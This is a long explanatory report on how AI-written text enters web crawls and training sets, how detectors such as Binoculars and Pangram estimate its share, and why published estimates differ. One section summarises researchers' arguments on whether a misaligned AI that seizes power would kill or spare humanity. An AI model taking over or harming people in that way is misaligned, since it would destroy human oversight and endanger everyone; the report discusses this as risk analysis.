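# AI-written text in web crawls and the attitudes that future language models learn

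## How web text becomes training data, and why its attitudes matter

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text, and most of the text they learn from comes from the public web. For most of the web's history, this was text written by people, along with a good deal of spam and boilerplate. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing share of the web. The programs that collect web pages pick up this text with everything else, and developers train new models on it, so each generation learns partly from the writing of earlier ones.

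Chatbots usually write in a polite, explanatory style. In this report, "assistant prose" means any text in that style, whether it appears in a conversation, an article or sales copy. A web full of it might make later models better disposed toward people, change only their tone, or pass on the faults of the models that wrote it. Knowing how a page gets from a website into a model helps explain how any of this could happen.

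### Following one page

Suppose a gardener publishes a page in March 2024 about pruning apple trees. Near the end, she tells beginners not to worry, because everyone cuts too much in the first year. That sentence can affect a language model only if it gets through a series of steps, very few of which depend on the page's subject or its kind tone.

First, a crawler has to find the page. A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more, and the stored copies make up a web crawl. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a free public archive of these copies, with a new crawl about once a month. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to keep out. It also gives priority to addresses that are only a few links from the core of the web, so it is more likely to download the gardener's page if other gardening sites link to her site.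 A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of this archive.

Common Crawl's October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, and most pages in such an archive are not new. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), about 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited. The rest were repeat visits, and even a page at a new address may be years old. The AI-written share of all pages in a crawl can therefore be very different from the AI-written share among new pages.

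The next steps depend on the developer, and the companies behind closed models do not publish their methods. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Olmo 3*, which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They began with 104 crawls, ending in December 2024, and used software to extract the readable text from each page's code. Then they discarded pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages not in English. The apple-tree page would probably pass all of these filters.

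Next, Ettinger and colleagues removed copies. A page that stays online for years turns up in many crawls, and other sites copy it. From each set of near-identical versions, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. They also cut long passages that recurred across the collection, such as standard headers and footers, but kept at least one copy of each.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left (billions) |
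| --- | --- |
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 |
| After filtering | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 |

Fewer than 4% of the original documents remain at the end. A distinct page in ordinary English is much more likely to remain than that figure suggests, because so many of the removed documents are copies of ones that were kept.

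The surviving pages then get a quality score. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which is itself only a stand-in for scores on later tests. That definition fits much of this work. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier using ordinary web text as the negative examples. The positive examples came from a collection of plain-language explanations on Reddit and three collections of chatbot material, including a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. So pages that read like helpful answers should score well, possibly including the gardener's.

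No step so far measures the attitude a page expresses toward people. The closest is a safety filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on Common Crawl data up to October 2025, with a classifier to remove text that the developers' policies prohibit. Such a filter might catch a violent threat, but it isn't designed to favor the gardener's reassurance over a curt sentence with the same advice.

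The score also affects how often a page appears. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to find the best proportions of topics. The best mixture was weighted heavily toward science, mathematics and software, which probably reduces the share of hobby pages. Within each topic, they repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times, so the gardener's sentence might enter the training text seven times, once or not at all.

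In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe the last step before training a small model whose every training step outsiders can check. They shuffle the documents, join them end to end with a separator after each one, and cut the resulting stream into windows of 4,097 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A page about apple trees may share a window with half a physics lecture and a hotel review. Unless the text carries a byline, nothing in the window shows who or what wrote it.

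### From base model to assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated across trillions of tokens: given the tokens so far, predict the next one. A window of 4,097 tokens yields 4,096 such predictions. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, its average error on the window, called the loss, is

loss = −(1/4096) × Σ log p(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t), for t from 1 to 4096.

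After each batch of windows, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real text more probable. The loss formula does not measure whether the text is true or kind, so the model's loss falls when it makes reassurance more probable on pages like the gardener's, or abuse more probable on abusive pages.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on selected material. The first, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens. More than half of these were synthetic data, meaning text that developers produce deliberately for training. Some of the synthetic data already consisted of instructions with answers, so the line between a base model and an assistant is less clear than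 the definitions suggest.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, this took three steps. The model first imitated example answers. It then trained on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to make the better kind more likely. Finally, it produced its own answers and was rewarded for good ones, such as correct solutions to math problems. Post-training took about 9 days in total, compared with about 47 for everything before it.

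A model picks up any attitudes it learns from the web before the developer trains it with chosen examples and rewards.

### Would any kindness carry over?

The attitude mix of a body of text is the proportions of friendly, neutral, indifferent and hostile expressions toward people in it. Some writers think this mix could matter a great deal one day. They hope that a very capable AI system would have absorbed some goodwill toward people from the human text it trained on, even if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. In a 2023 exchange, two AI risk researchers set out what would depend on whether it had.

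Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a powerful AI with no concern for people at all would destroy them. It could use the energy in living things and the energy of the sun, without which the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to stop humanity from building a rival. He noted that horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like having them around. An AI that cared about humans similarly would spare them, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

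In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that Soares had overlooked how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. It might gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. Human societies devote more than a trillionth of their resources to many causes. In a later exchange with Soares, he added that humans, the one known example of a smart mind, devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, and that AI systems are trained to imitate humans who are known to be kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about one half.

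If sparing people takes almost no resources, as Christiano argues, a faint dislike could be as decisive as a faint kindness. Human text contains plenty of dislike and even more indifference. People who are fond of animals also eat them in enormous numbers, and a system that copied human attitudes toward the weak might copy that indifference too.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts occur in its training text. If a young system did, they would mostly expect those preferences to vanish once it began to reflect on and modify itself. They also say that a system that absorbed preferences indiscriminately would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, unless something biased it toward the things people speak of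 fondly. A lot of friendly text on the web could be one source of such a bias, but it wouldn't address their first two doubts.

It also wouldn't settle what kind of caring the system ended up with. Soares and Yudkowsky list many ways to care a little about "free people getting what they want", most of them dreadful. For example, an AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that kindness served certain functions for our ancestors, and that a mind can perform the same functions in many ways without being kind, which bears more directly on polite prose.

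In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs with the wrong goals seize power, there is an 85% chance they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from bargains with other powerful beings. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and is enough to save people from the AIs' industrial expansion at around 70%. A small motive would be much less likely to protect people if killing them helped the AIs take power, or if the AIs wanted to harm them. Greenblatt thinks a desire to harm people is unlikely, but he considers that it might arise if AIs become fixated on humans because humans are so prominent in training.

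All of these figures are guesses about systems that do not exist. Researchers can use current models to test the narrower question of whether the attitudes in a model's training text change how it behaves toward people at all.

### The argument in five premises

The argument below is that the web may be getting kinder, to the benefit of future models, even though nobody set out to make it so.

1. A large and rising share of crawled text is AI-written, meaning that a language model generated it or substantially edited it.
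2. That text reaches training sets.
3. It is friendlier to people than the human text it dilutes.
4. Models take on dispositions from the attitudes in their pretraining text.
5. Those dispositions survive post-training.

If all five hold, later models will be better disposed toward people than models that learned from human text alone.

A simple formula combines the first three premises. Let s be the AI-written share of a training set, and let a and h be the proportions of expressions toward people that are friendly in the AI-written and human-written parts. The proportion in the whole set is then s × a + (1 − s) × h, which differs from the all-human figure by s × (a − h). With made-up values, if a fifth of the text is AI-written and half of its expressions toward people are friendly, against 30% in human text, the friendly proportion rises from 30% to 34%. There is no shift if the set contains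 no AI-written text or if both parts are equally friendly, and the shift reverses if the human text is friendlier. Because of the filtering and repetition that the gardener's page went through, s could be higher or lower than the AI-written share of the crawl. Whether the shift in the text affects the behaviour of a finished assistant depends on premises 4 and 5.

The main opposing worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety or accuracy over several generations. A politer web might then produce models that are less capable, or that have lost rarer human attitudes along with rarer facts.

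## What counts as AI-written text and how it is detected

The AI-written share of a training set depends on what counts as AI-written, and researchers can only measure it with detectors that make mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts text that a language model generated or revised, and estimates that just under a quarter of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026.

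A page that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request is fully generated, and the gardener's page, which she typed herself, is human, but a lot of writing falls in between. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change text the user had supplied.

### Three hard cases

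A chatbot asked to polish the gardener's draft might correct two commas, or it might rewrite every sentence, keeping her ideas but little of her wording. Thai and colleagues treat AI authorship as a matter of degree. They convert the original and edited versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure the distance between them. They count a text as human if the distance is below 0.03, a cut-off they chose by looking at small edits. They count it as fully generated if the distance is above 0.15, the value that best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had written from scratch. When they tried the preset commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, "Fix any mistakes" changed texts least, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" changed them most.

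Some edits bear directly on attitudes. One of the requests that Thai and colleagues collected is "Edit this to sound more polite". Such an edit could change how a page addresses its readers without changing any of its facts.

A human page with one generated paragraph mixes human and AI text, but every word has a clear author. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that separately measures how much of a text a model edited and how heavily it edited those parts, then multiplies the two. If a model wrote one paragraph in five, the product is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A light polish of the whole page could also score 0.2 (1 × 0.2), although the two pages are very different.

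Studies of the web differ in how they handle a page that contains one generated paragraph. Visokay and colleagues give the whole page one score. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests only the longest paragraph on each page, so the generated paragraph counts only if it is the longest. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites from 15 pages each and counts a site as human if people wrote its pages and a model polished them.

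Translations are harder to classify. When a language model translates the gardener's page into Spanish, it chooses every word but adds almost none of the content. The definition above makes the Spanish page AI-written, and the OpenAI study also counts translation as changing a user's text. But the translation probably keeps most of the gardener's attitude, so a count that includes translations will overstate how much of the web expresses a chatbot's attitudes. It is also unclear how well detectors work on translated pages. The editing requests that Thai and colleagues used for training cover tone, grammar, paraphrase and much else, but not translation. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, proposes a scheme that would suit these cases better, with four classes that separate who created a text from who edited it.

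### Binoculars: comparing two models' predictions

Text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models. The loss formula from pretraining can measure this on any page, with a lower average loss meaning more predictable text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, show why this measure isn't enough to identify machine-written text. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The response contained such odd combinations of words that, to a model that hadn't seen the request, it was less predictable than typical human writing.

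The Binoculars detector corrects for this by estimating how predictable the text should have been. It uses two closely related models, the base model Falcon-7B and its chat version, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

1. The chat version reads the text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. The average of −log(probability) is its surprise at the text.
2. At every position, the base model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The program calculates how surprised the chat version would be, on average, if the next token followed those probabilities. This is the expected surprise.
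3. The program divides the surprise by the expected surprise. A score below a fixed threshold, 0.901 in the original version, marks the text as machine-written.

In symbols, for a text of L tokens,

score = [−(1/L) × Σ log C(actual token)] / [−(1/L) × Σ Σ B(v) × log C(v)],

where C and B are the probabilities from the chat version and the base model, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary.

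Suppose only "winter" or "spring" can follow the phrase "prune the tree in late". The base model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the chat version gives them 80% and 20%. The chat version's surprise is then 0.22 for "winter" and 1.61 for "spring", so the expected surprise is 0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.64. At this position, "winter" lowers the page's score and "spring" raises it. Text that repeatedly uses the likelier word gets a low score even if its subject is strange; the capybara text scored 0.73.

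Hans and colleagues found that the detector Binoculars, which was not trained on any of ChatGPT's writing, detected more than 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. It can still misclassify human text that often appears in training data. For example, a system by He and Govindan that uses Binoculars flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

### Pangram and EditLens: learning from examples

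The other main kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled texts. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the first version of Pangram, a commercial detector. Its training pairs human texts with AI-generated counterparts, called "synthetic mirrors", so that the classifier can't tell the two apart by subject alone. Training also concentrates on human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI-generated, which lowers the false-positive rate. Later versions score each segment of a text before labelling the whole, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

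EditLens, from the same company, extends the method to edited text. Thai and colleagues began with reviews, stories, news and educational web pages that people wrote before 2022. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a mirror of each text and edit the originals in response to requests like the ones above. They measured the distance between each original and its edited version, and rescaled it to a score from 0 (human) to 1 (fully generated). They then trained a language model to predict that score from the edited version alone, because pages found on the web come without their original drafts.

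Such a system might detect editing of any kind rather than AI editing specifically. To check, Thai and colleagues had models edit texts that were already AI-generated. The average score fell by only 0.05, whereas the same editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38. When human experts edited AI-generated text, the score fell in 89% of cases. EditLens sorted texts into human, edited and generated with 90% accuracy. It may rely partly on stock phrases, since *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text.

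Pangram's developers have also released a smaller EditLens model that anyone can run. Visokay and colleagues call it the open Pangram model and tested it alongside Binoculars. The first three rows below show sensitivity, so higher is better. The last two show false positives.

| Share of texts flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated English text | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| English text that people and models wrote together | 94.2% | 34.1% |
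| AI-generated text in eight other languages | 36.3% | 15.1% |
| English-only web pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Bilingual web pages from before 2022 | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The two detectors do equally well on fully generated English, but Binoculars misses most of the mixed text. Researchers who use Binoculars alone are therefore counting mostly fully generated pages, even if their definition of AI-written text includes mixed text.

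### Short pages, other languages and newer models

A short text gives a detector little evidence. On one dataset that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens. Visokay and colleagues found that it also wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest English pages from before 2022 and 1.3% of the longest. The open Pangram model had its highest false positive rate, 5.9%, on the longest pages. Pangram needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, so their estimates mostly omit individual posts and comments.

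Both open detectors miss most AI-generated text in languages other than English. Pangram 4, the commercial version, caught 70.8% of the same texts, so much of the problem lies with the open detectors. But the benchmark is narrow, with no French, Spanish or Japanese, and its AI-generated texts come from models of about 2023. More than half of the non-English pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled were in languages in which they could not check the detectors.

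Detectors trained on text from older models do worse on text from newer ones. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on text from Llama 3.3, which it hadn't trained on, its F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.904 to 0.850. Open detectors fail on text from the newest models, according to He and Govindan. They say a commercial detector would fix this for their system, at more than 300 times the cost.

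*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), written by the detector's developers, reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%. Tests by Visokay and colleagues support the false-positive figure fairly well, since Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. But their results also imply that it missed about 13% of the AI-generated English texts in the table's first row. Miss rates depend heavily on which AI-generated texts researchers test.

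Checking more pages per website reduces detection errors, because mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out. A classifier by He and Govindan, which uses the detector Binoculars, missed about 15% of mostly AI-generated sites when it checked one page per site and 1.5% when it checked 15.

### From flagged share to true share

Someone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them without knowing which flags are wrong. Let p be the true share of AI-written pages. The detector flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. It also flags a fraction of the human pages, whose share is 1 − p, equal to its false-positive rate. So

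flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Collecting the terms in p gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of AI-written pages from the share a detector flags and the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5%. The true share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 22.8%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 228 are AI-written. The detector catches 165 of them and wrongly flags 35 of the 772 human-written pages, for a total of 200 flags. The true share is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses 63 AI-written pages but wrongly flags only 35 human-written ones.

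With a false-positive rate of 1%, the same 200 flags imply a true share of 26.6%. Visokay and colleagues found this difference in practice. They set the open Pangram model to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but on real English-only pages it wrongly flagged 4.5%. The false flags cluster on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger them.

Sensitivity matters as much. The open Pangram model had a sensitivity of 89.9% on all of Visokay and colleagues' fully generated English texts, but only 72.5% when texts from the collection it had trained on were excluded. Using 89.9% in the example above would have given 18.1% instead of 22.8%.

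The correction magnifies errors when sensitivity is low. The open Pangram model's sensitivity outside English is 36.3%, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of nearly three points in the corrected estimate. Some studies skip the correction. Dolezal and colleagues and the Pew Research Center both reported the share of pages that a version of Pangram flagged.

### Estimating the errors from old crawls

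The simple formula assumes that both error rates are known and are the same for every page. Visokay and colleagues drop those assumptions in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges to fit the data. They used detector results for 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, dated January 2019 to August 2026. The open Pangram model scored every page, and Binoculars scored the pages that contained any English.

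Thirty of the archives date from before 2022, when capable language models had written very little of the web, so nearly every flag in them must be a false positive. The researchers used these flags to measure the false-positive rate on ordinary web pages by language, length, domain type and prominence, and found a rate of 28.5% on bilingual pages. To check that the flagged pages weren't early machine text, they ran Pangram 4 on a sample that included 1,593 pages the open model had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593.

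Old crawls contain almost no AI text, so they can't be used to measure how much of it a detector misses. The model instead estimates this from benchmarks of labelled AI text, and its uncertainty accounts for the wide variation in results between them. On English benchmarks that the open Pangram detector hadn't trained on, its sensitivity ranges from 66% to 100%.

It then combines the two detectors. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a page is

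p × (sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate 1 × false-positive rate 2).

Similar expressions apply to pages that only one detector flags, or that neither flags. The model estimates p and the error rates jointly from all of these counts. It lets each detector's error rates change once after 2021, because the web and the language models that write some of its text have both changed. It also weights each type of page by how common that type is in the crawl.

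The two detectors' errors are nearly independent on human text. Of 1.77 million pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text, however, the detectors tend to miss the same pages, so the researchers expect their estimate to be somewhat too low.

### Where the model is weak

In practice, the estimate depends mostly on the open Pangram model, because Binoculars contributed much less than its benchmark results suggested it would. The correction formula divides by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which is zero for a detector that flags pages at random. In the initial calibration, this difference was between −0.06 and 0.04 for Binoculars, depending on the type of page. Its estimated sensitivity was 4.6%, compared with 34% to 73% on the benchmarks, and the shift after 2021 raises it to only about 18%. In the most recent crawls, Binoculars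 flagged 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged.

That detector's fitted sensitivity is surprisingly high. Its denominator reaches 0.97 for some English pages, which requires a sensitivity of about 97% or more. The later shift lowers this to roughly 93%, still far above the 72.5% from benchmarks of fully generated text. The higher figure might be right, since it is close to the open Pangram model's 94% on essays that people wrote with current models. If 72.5% is closer to the true sensitivity on web pages, the published estimate for English pages is too low.

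Web data alone can't show whether a rise in flagged pages comes from more AI-written text or from the detector catching more of it. If flags rise from 20% to 25% of pages while the false-positive rate stays at 4.5% and sensitivity stays at 72.5%, the AI-written share has grown from 22.8% to about 30%. But the same rise in flags would occur if the share stayed at 22.8% and sensitivity rose to 94%, perhaps because newer models write in a more recognizable way. Visokay and colleagues address this by assuming that sensitivity probably changed only a little, and only once.

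The overall estimate for August 2026 stays between 22.3% and 24.2% when the researchers vary the details of that assumption. It rises to 27.7% if they allow no shift, though that version fits the data much worse. For pages without English, which only the open Pangram model scored, the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%. The evidence for growth itself is much stronger. When the researchers held the AI-written share constant over time, the fit was far worse than with no shift, and the open Pangram model came out worse than chance on English pages.

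In a small trial, the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually from crawl to crawl, which fitted the trial data about as well as a single shift. The estimated level of AI-written text in the latest crawls then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

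## How much of the web is written by AI

Recent estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 7% to 50%, mostly because studies use different denominators. For example, a web might have 1,000 pages on 100 sites, with 200 of the pages published this year. Suppose language models wrote 100 of the new pages and none of the older ones, and those 100 pages make up the entire content of five sites. AI would then have written 50% of new pages and 10% of all pages, and 5% of sites would be mostly AI-written.

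The share of all pages comes closest to what a developer collects, and the share of new pages shows where it is heading.

### Five studies and what they counted

Visokay and colleagues used by far the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains (a domain is a registered name such as example.org). They estimate that 23.6% of pages across all languages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. This estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which make up 58% of the pages Common Crawl captured. The same statistical model gives a share of 1.9% for December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, so one or two percentage points of the 2026 figure may also be detector error.

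For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last crawl, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. About 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and among the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The 35% is an average over more than three and a half years, so the share among pages from 2026 is probably higher. Dated pages are also not typical of the web, since a blog post is more likely to carry a date than a plumber's contact page.

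Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 addresses the archive had just saved for the first time, with no more than one from any site. They kept pages that had an English paragraph of at least 100 words. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of the pages from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Dolezal and colleagues call the sampled pages "newly published websites" somewhat loosely, because an address that is new to the archive can belong to an old site, and some of the pages may have been online for years before the archive found them. Such old pages would lower the figure.

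The highest of the five figures comes from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) put the AI share of new English articles at 49.9% for the first quarter of the year. Graphite took 55,400 articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, ran them through three commercial detectors, and averaged the results. An article generally counts as AI-written if AI wrote most of it. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT, though some of those flags may be correct, since a site can rewrite an article and keep the old date. On 6,000 test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each detector missed less than 2% on average. But a model wrote each of these articles in one go from a short summary, and Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked.

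Graphite sampled only pages that were labelled as articles in their code and that its own classifier identified as articles or lists. The sample therefore excludes shop pages, forums, contact pages and most of the rest of the web. The pages it includes are of a kind that companies publish in bulk to attract visitors from search engines.

He and Govindan used a system called DeGenTWeb to count sites whose informational prose is mostly machine-written. They sampled about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl archives dated January 2020 to July 2026. Only 117,069 had the 15 pages of English prose that the system needs, and 7.3% of those were mostly machine-written. They then grouped the sites by the date of the earliest page in the sample. The share was 2.0% for sites first seen in the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025, and 20.9% for the first half of 2026. The 20.9% covers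 only the 2,839 sites first seen in early 2026, although the abstract gives it as the share of sites that Common Crawl archived in that period.

These site figures are all lower bounds, because DeGenTWeb relies on Binoculars, which misses text from the newest models. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with Wix's AI website builder, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them.

| Study | What it counts | Sample | Date of estimate | AI-written share |
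| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500 or more characters of main text | 5.1 million pages, all languages | August 2026 | 24% (33% for pages only in English) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 490,000 pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | Part of the same sample | July 2026 | 35% |
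| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, one per site | Up to 10,000 addresses a month | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-written | 55,400 articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly AI-written | 2,839 sites | Early 2026 | 20.9% or more |
| He and Govindan | All English sites that are mostly AI-written | 117,069 sites | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% or more |

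Estimates depend on how much AI text a page must contain to be counted, as well as on which pages are sampled. He and Govindan cite a 2025 study by the search-software company Ahrefs, which estimated that 74% of 900,000 new pages included AI content. That count would presumably include a long article with one generated paragraph, which Graphite would classify as human-written.

### Two early claims

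None of the estimates for the web as a whole comes near two figures that have circulated for years.

In 2024, several news outlets reported that 57% of the web was AI-generated. The number comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Brian Thompson and colleagues. They studied sentences, collected before ChatGPT existed, for which software had found a translation elsewhere on the web. Of those sentences, 57% existed in at least three languages, and the low quality of such translations suggested that ordinary translation programs had produced many of them. The collection excluded sentences without a translation, so 57% is not a share of the web. Researchers He and Govindan cite the study for a narrower point, that much of the web in languages with little online text is machine-translated.

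The second figure is a forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), like many other sources, attributed it to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. That report, *Facing reality?*, is about deepfakes. It cites unnamed "experts" for the number and contains no measurements of its own. The forecast probably comes from a guess about video in Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes. The studies above don't cover images or video, so they can't be used to check the forecast for either. For text it was far too high, since even among new English articles the share is about half.

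### One detector, two answers

The hardest disagreement to explain is between two studies that ran the same open Pangram model on the same archive one month apart. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages in August. At the recent growth rate for such pages, one month explains less than one percentage point of the difference.

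Differences in what counts as an English page may explain a small part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues put pages that contain English and another language in a separate group, where the AI-written share is 20.2%. If the Pew sample includes such pages, the fair comparison is with the two groups combined, where the share is about 28%.

Page eligibility explains more of the difference between the estimates. Many crawled pages, such as login forms and lists of links, have hardly any prose. Bestvater and colleagues kept these pages in their sample, while Visokay and colleagues discarded them. If the discarded pages contain no AI-written text, 32.8% of eligible pages is about 19% of all pages (32.8 × 0.58).

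The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues used software that strips out menus, headers and footers and keeps the main text, while Bestvater and colleagues scored all the text in the body of the page. If a page surrounds 150 words of chatbot prose about a plumbing service with 300 words of menu entries and town names, most of its body text is not chatbot prose, and the detector could easily classify the page as human-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without text extraction and with every English page included, the open Pangram model would flag roughly 13% to 19% of pages. They describe this range as bracketing the Pew figure, but the Pew figure is 10%, which is below the range.

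The two studies also use different thresholds. On the detector's scale of 0 to 1, Bestvater and colleagues counted a page as AI-written if it scored at least 0.2, a value they chose to match the results of Pangram 3.3, a commercial version of the detector. This threshold flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, far fewer than Visokay and colleagues' threshold does, but the Pew procedure very likely also misses more AI-written text.

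The threshold is probably not the main cause, though. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 of their pages through Pangram 3.3, which has its own categories and needs no threshold from the user, and the overall shares came out close. (The two versions agreed on 96% of pages, which is less impressive than it sounds when nearly all pages are human. If they flagged similar numbers, about a third of the pages that one version flagged were pages that the other passed.)

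Correcting for detection errors makes little difference here. At the error rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues' model, the detector would flag about 33.5% of English-only pages. Correction lowers this to 32.8%, because the number of AI-written pages the detector misses nearly equals the number of other pages it wrongly flags. Bestvater and colleagues made no correction. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity between 72.5% and 93%, a correction would change their estimate of 10% to between 9.8% and 12.6%.

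That leaves a gap between Pew's figure of about 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 13% to 19%. Pew's figure would rise to 19% if the detector missed about half of the AI-written pages in the sample. This is possible when the prose sits among menus, but nobody has measured it. Visokay and colleagues' figure may instead be too high, perhaps because page templates cause more false positives now than they did before 2022. Running both procedures on the same pages would show which explanation is right, but neither team has reported doing so.

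A rough check against the studies of new pages makes the higher figure, a third of all English pages, look doubtful. If half of new English pages are AI-written, as Graphite found for articles, about two-thirds of all English pages would have to be new or rewritten since late 2024, when AI text reached that level. With the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for mid-2025, nearly all of them would have to be, unless the AI-written share of new pages has risen a good deal since. The Pew figures are consistent with each other if only about a quarter of English pages are newer than ChatGPT and the pages with dates are typical.

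For English pages with a reasonable amount of prose, the true AI-written share could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%. The lower figure is Pew's, recalculated as a share of eligible pages only.

### Has growth levelled off?

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It then leveled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Visokay and colleagues, however, found that growth in AI's share of all pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

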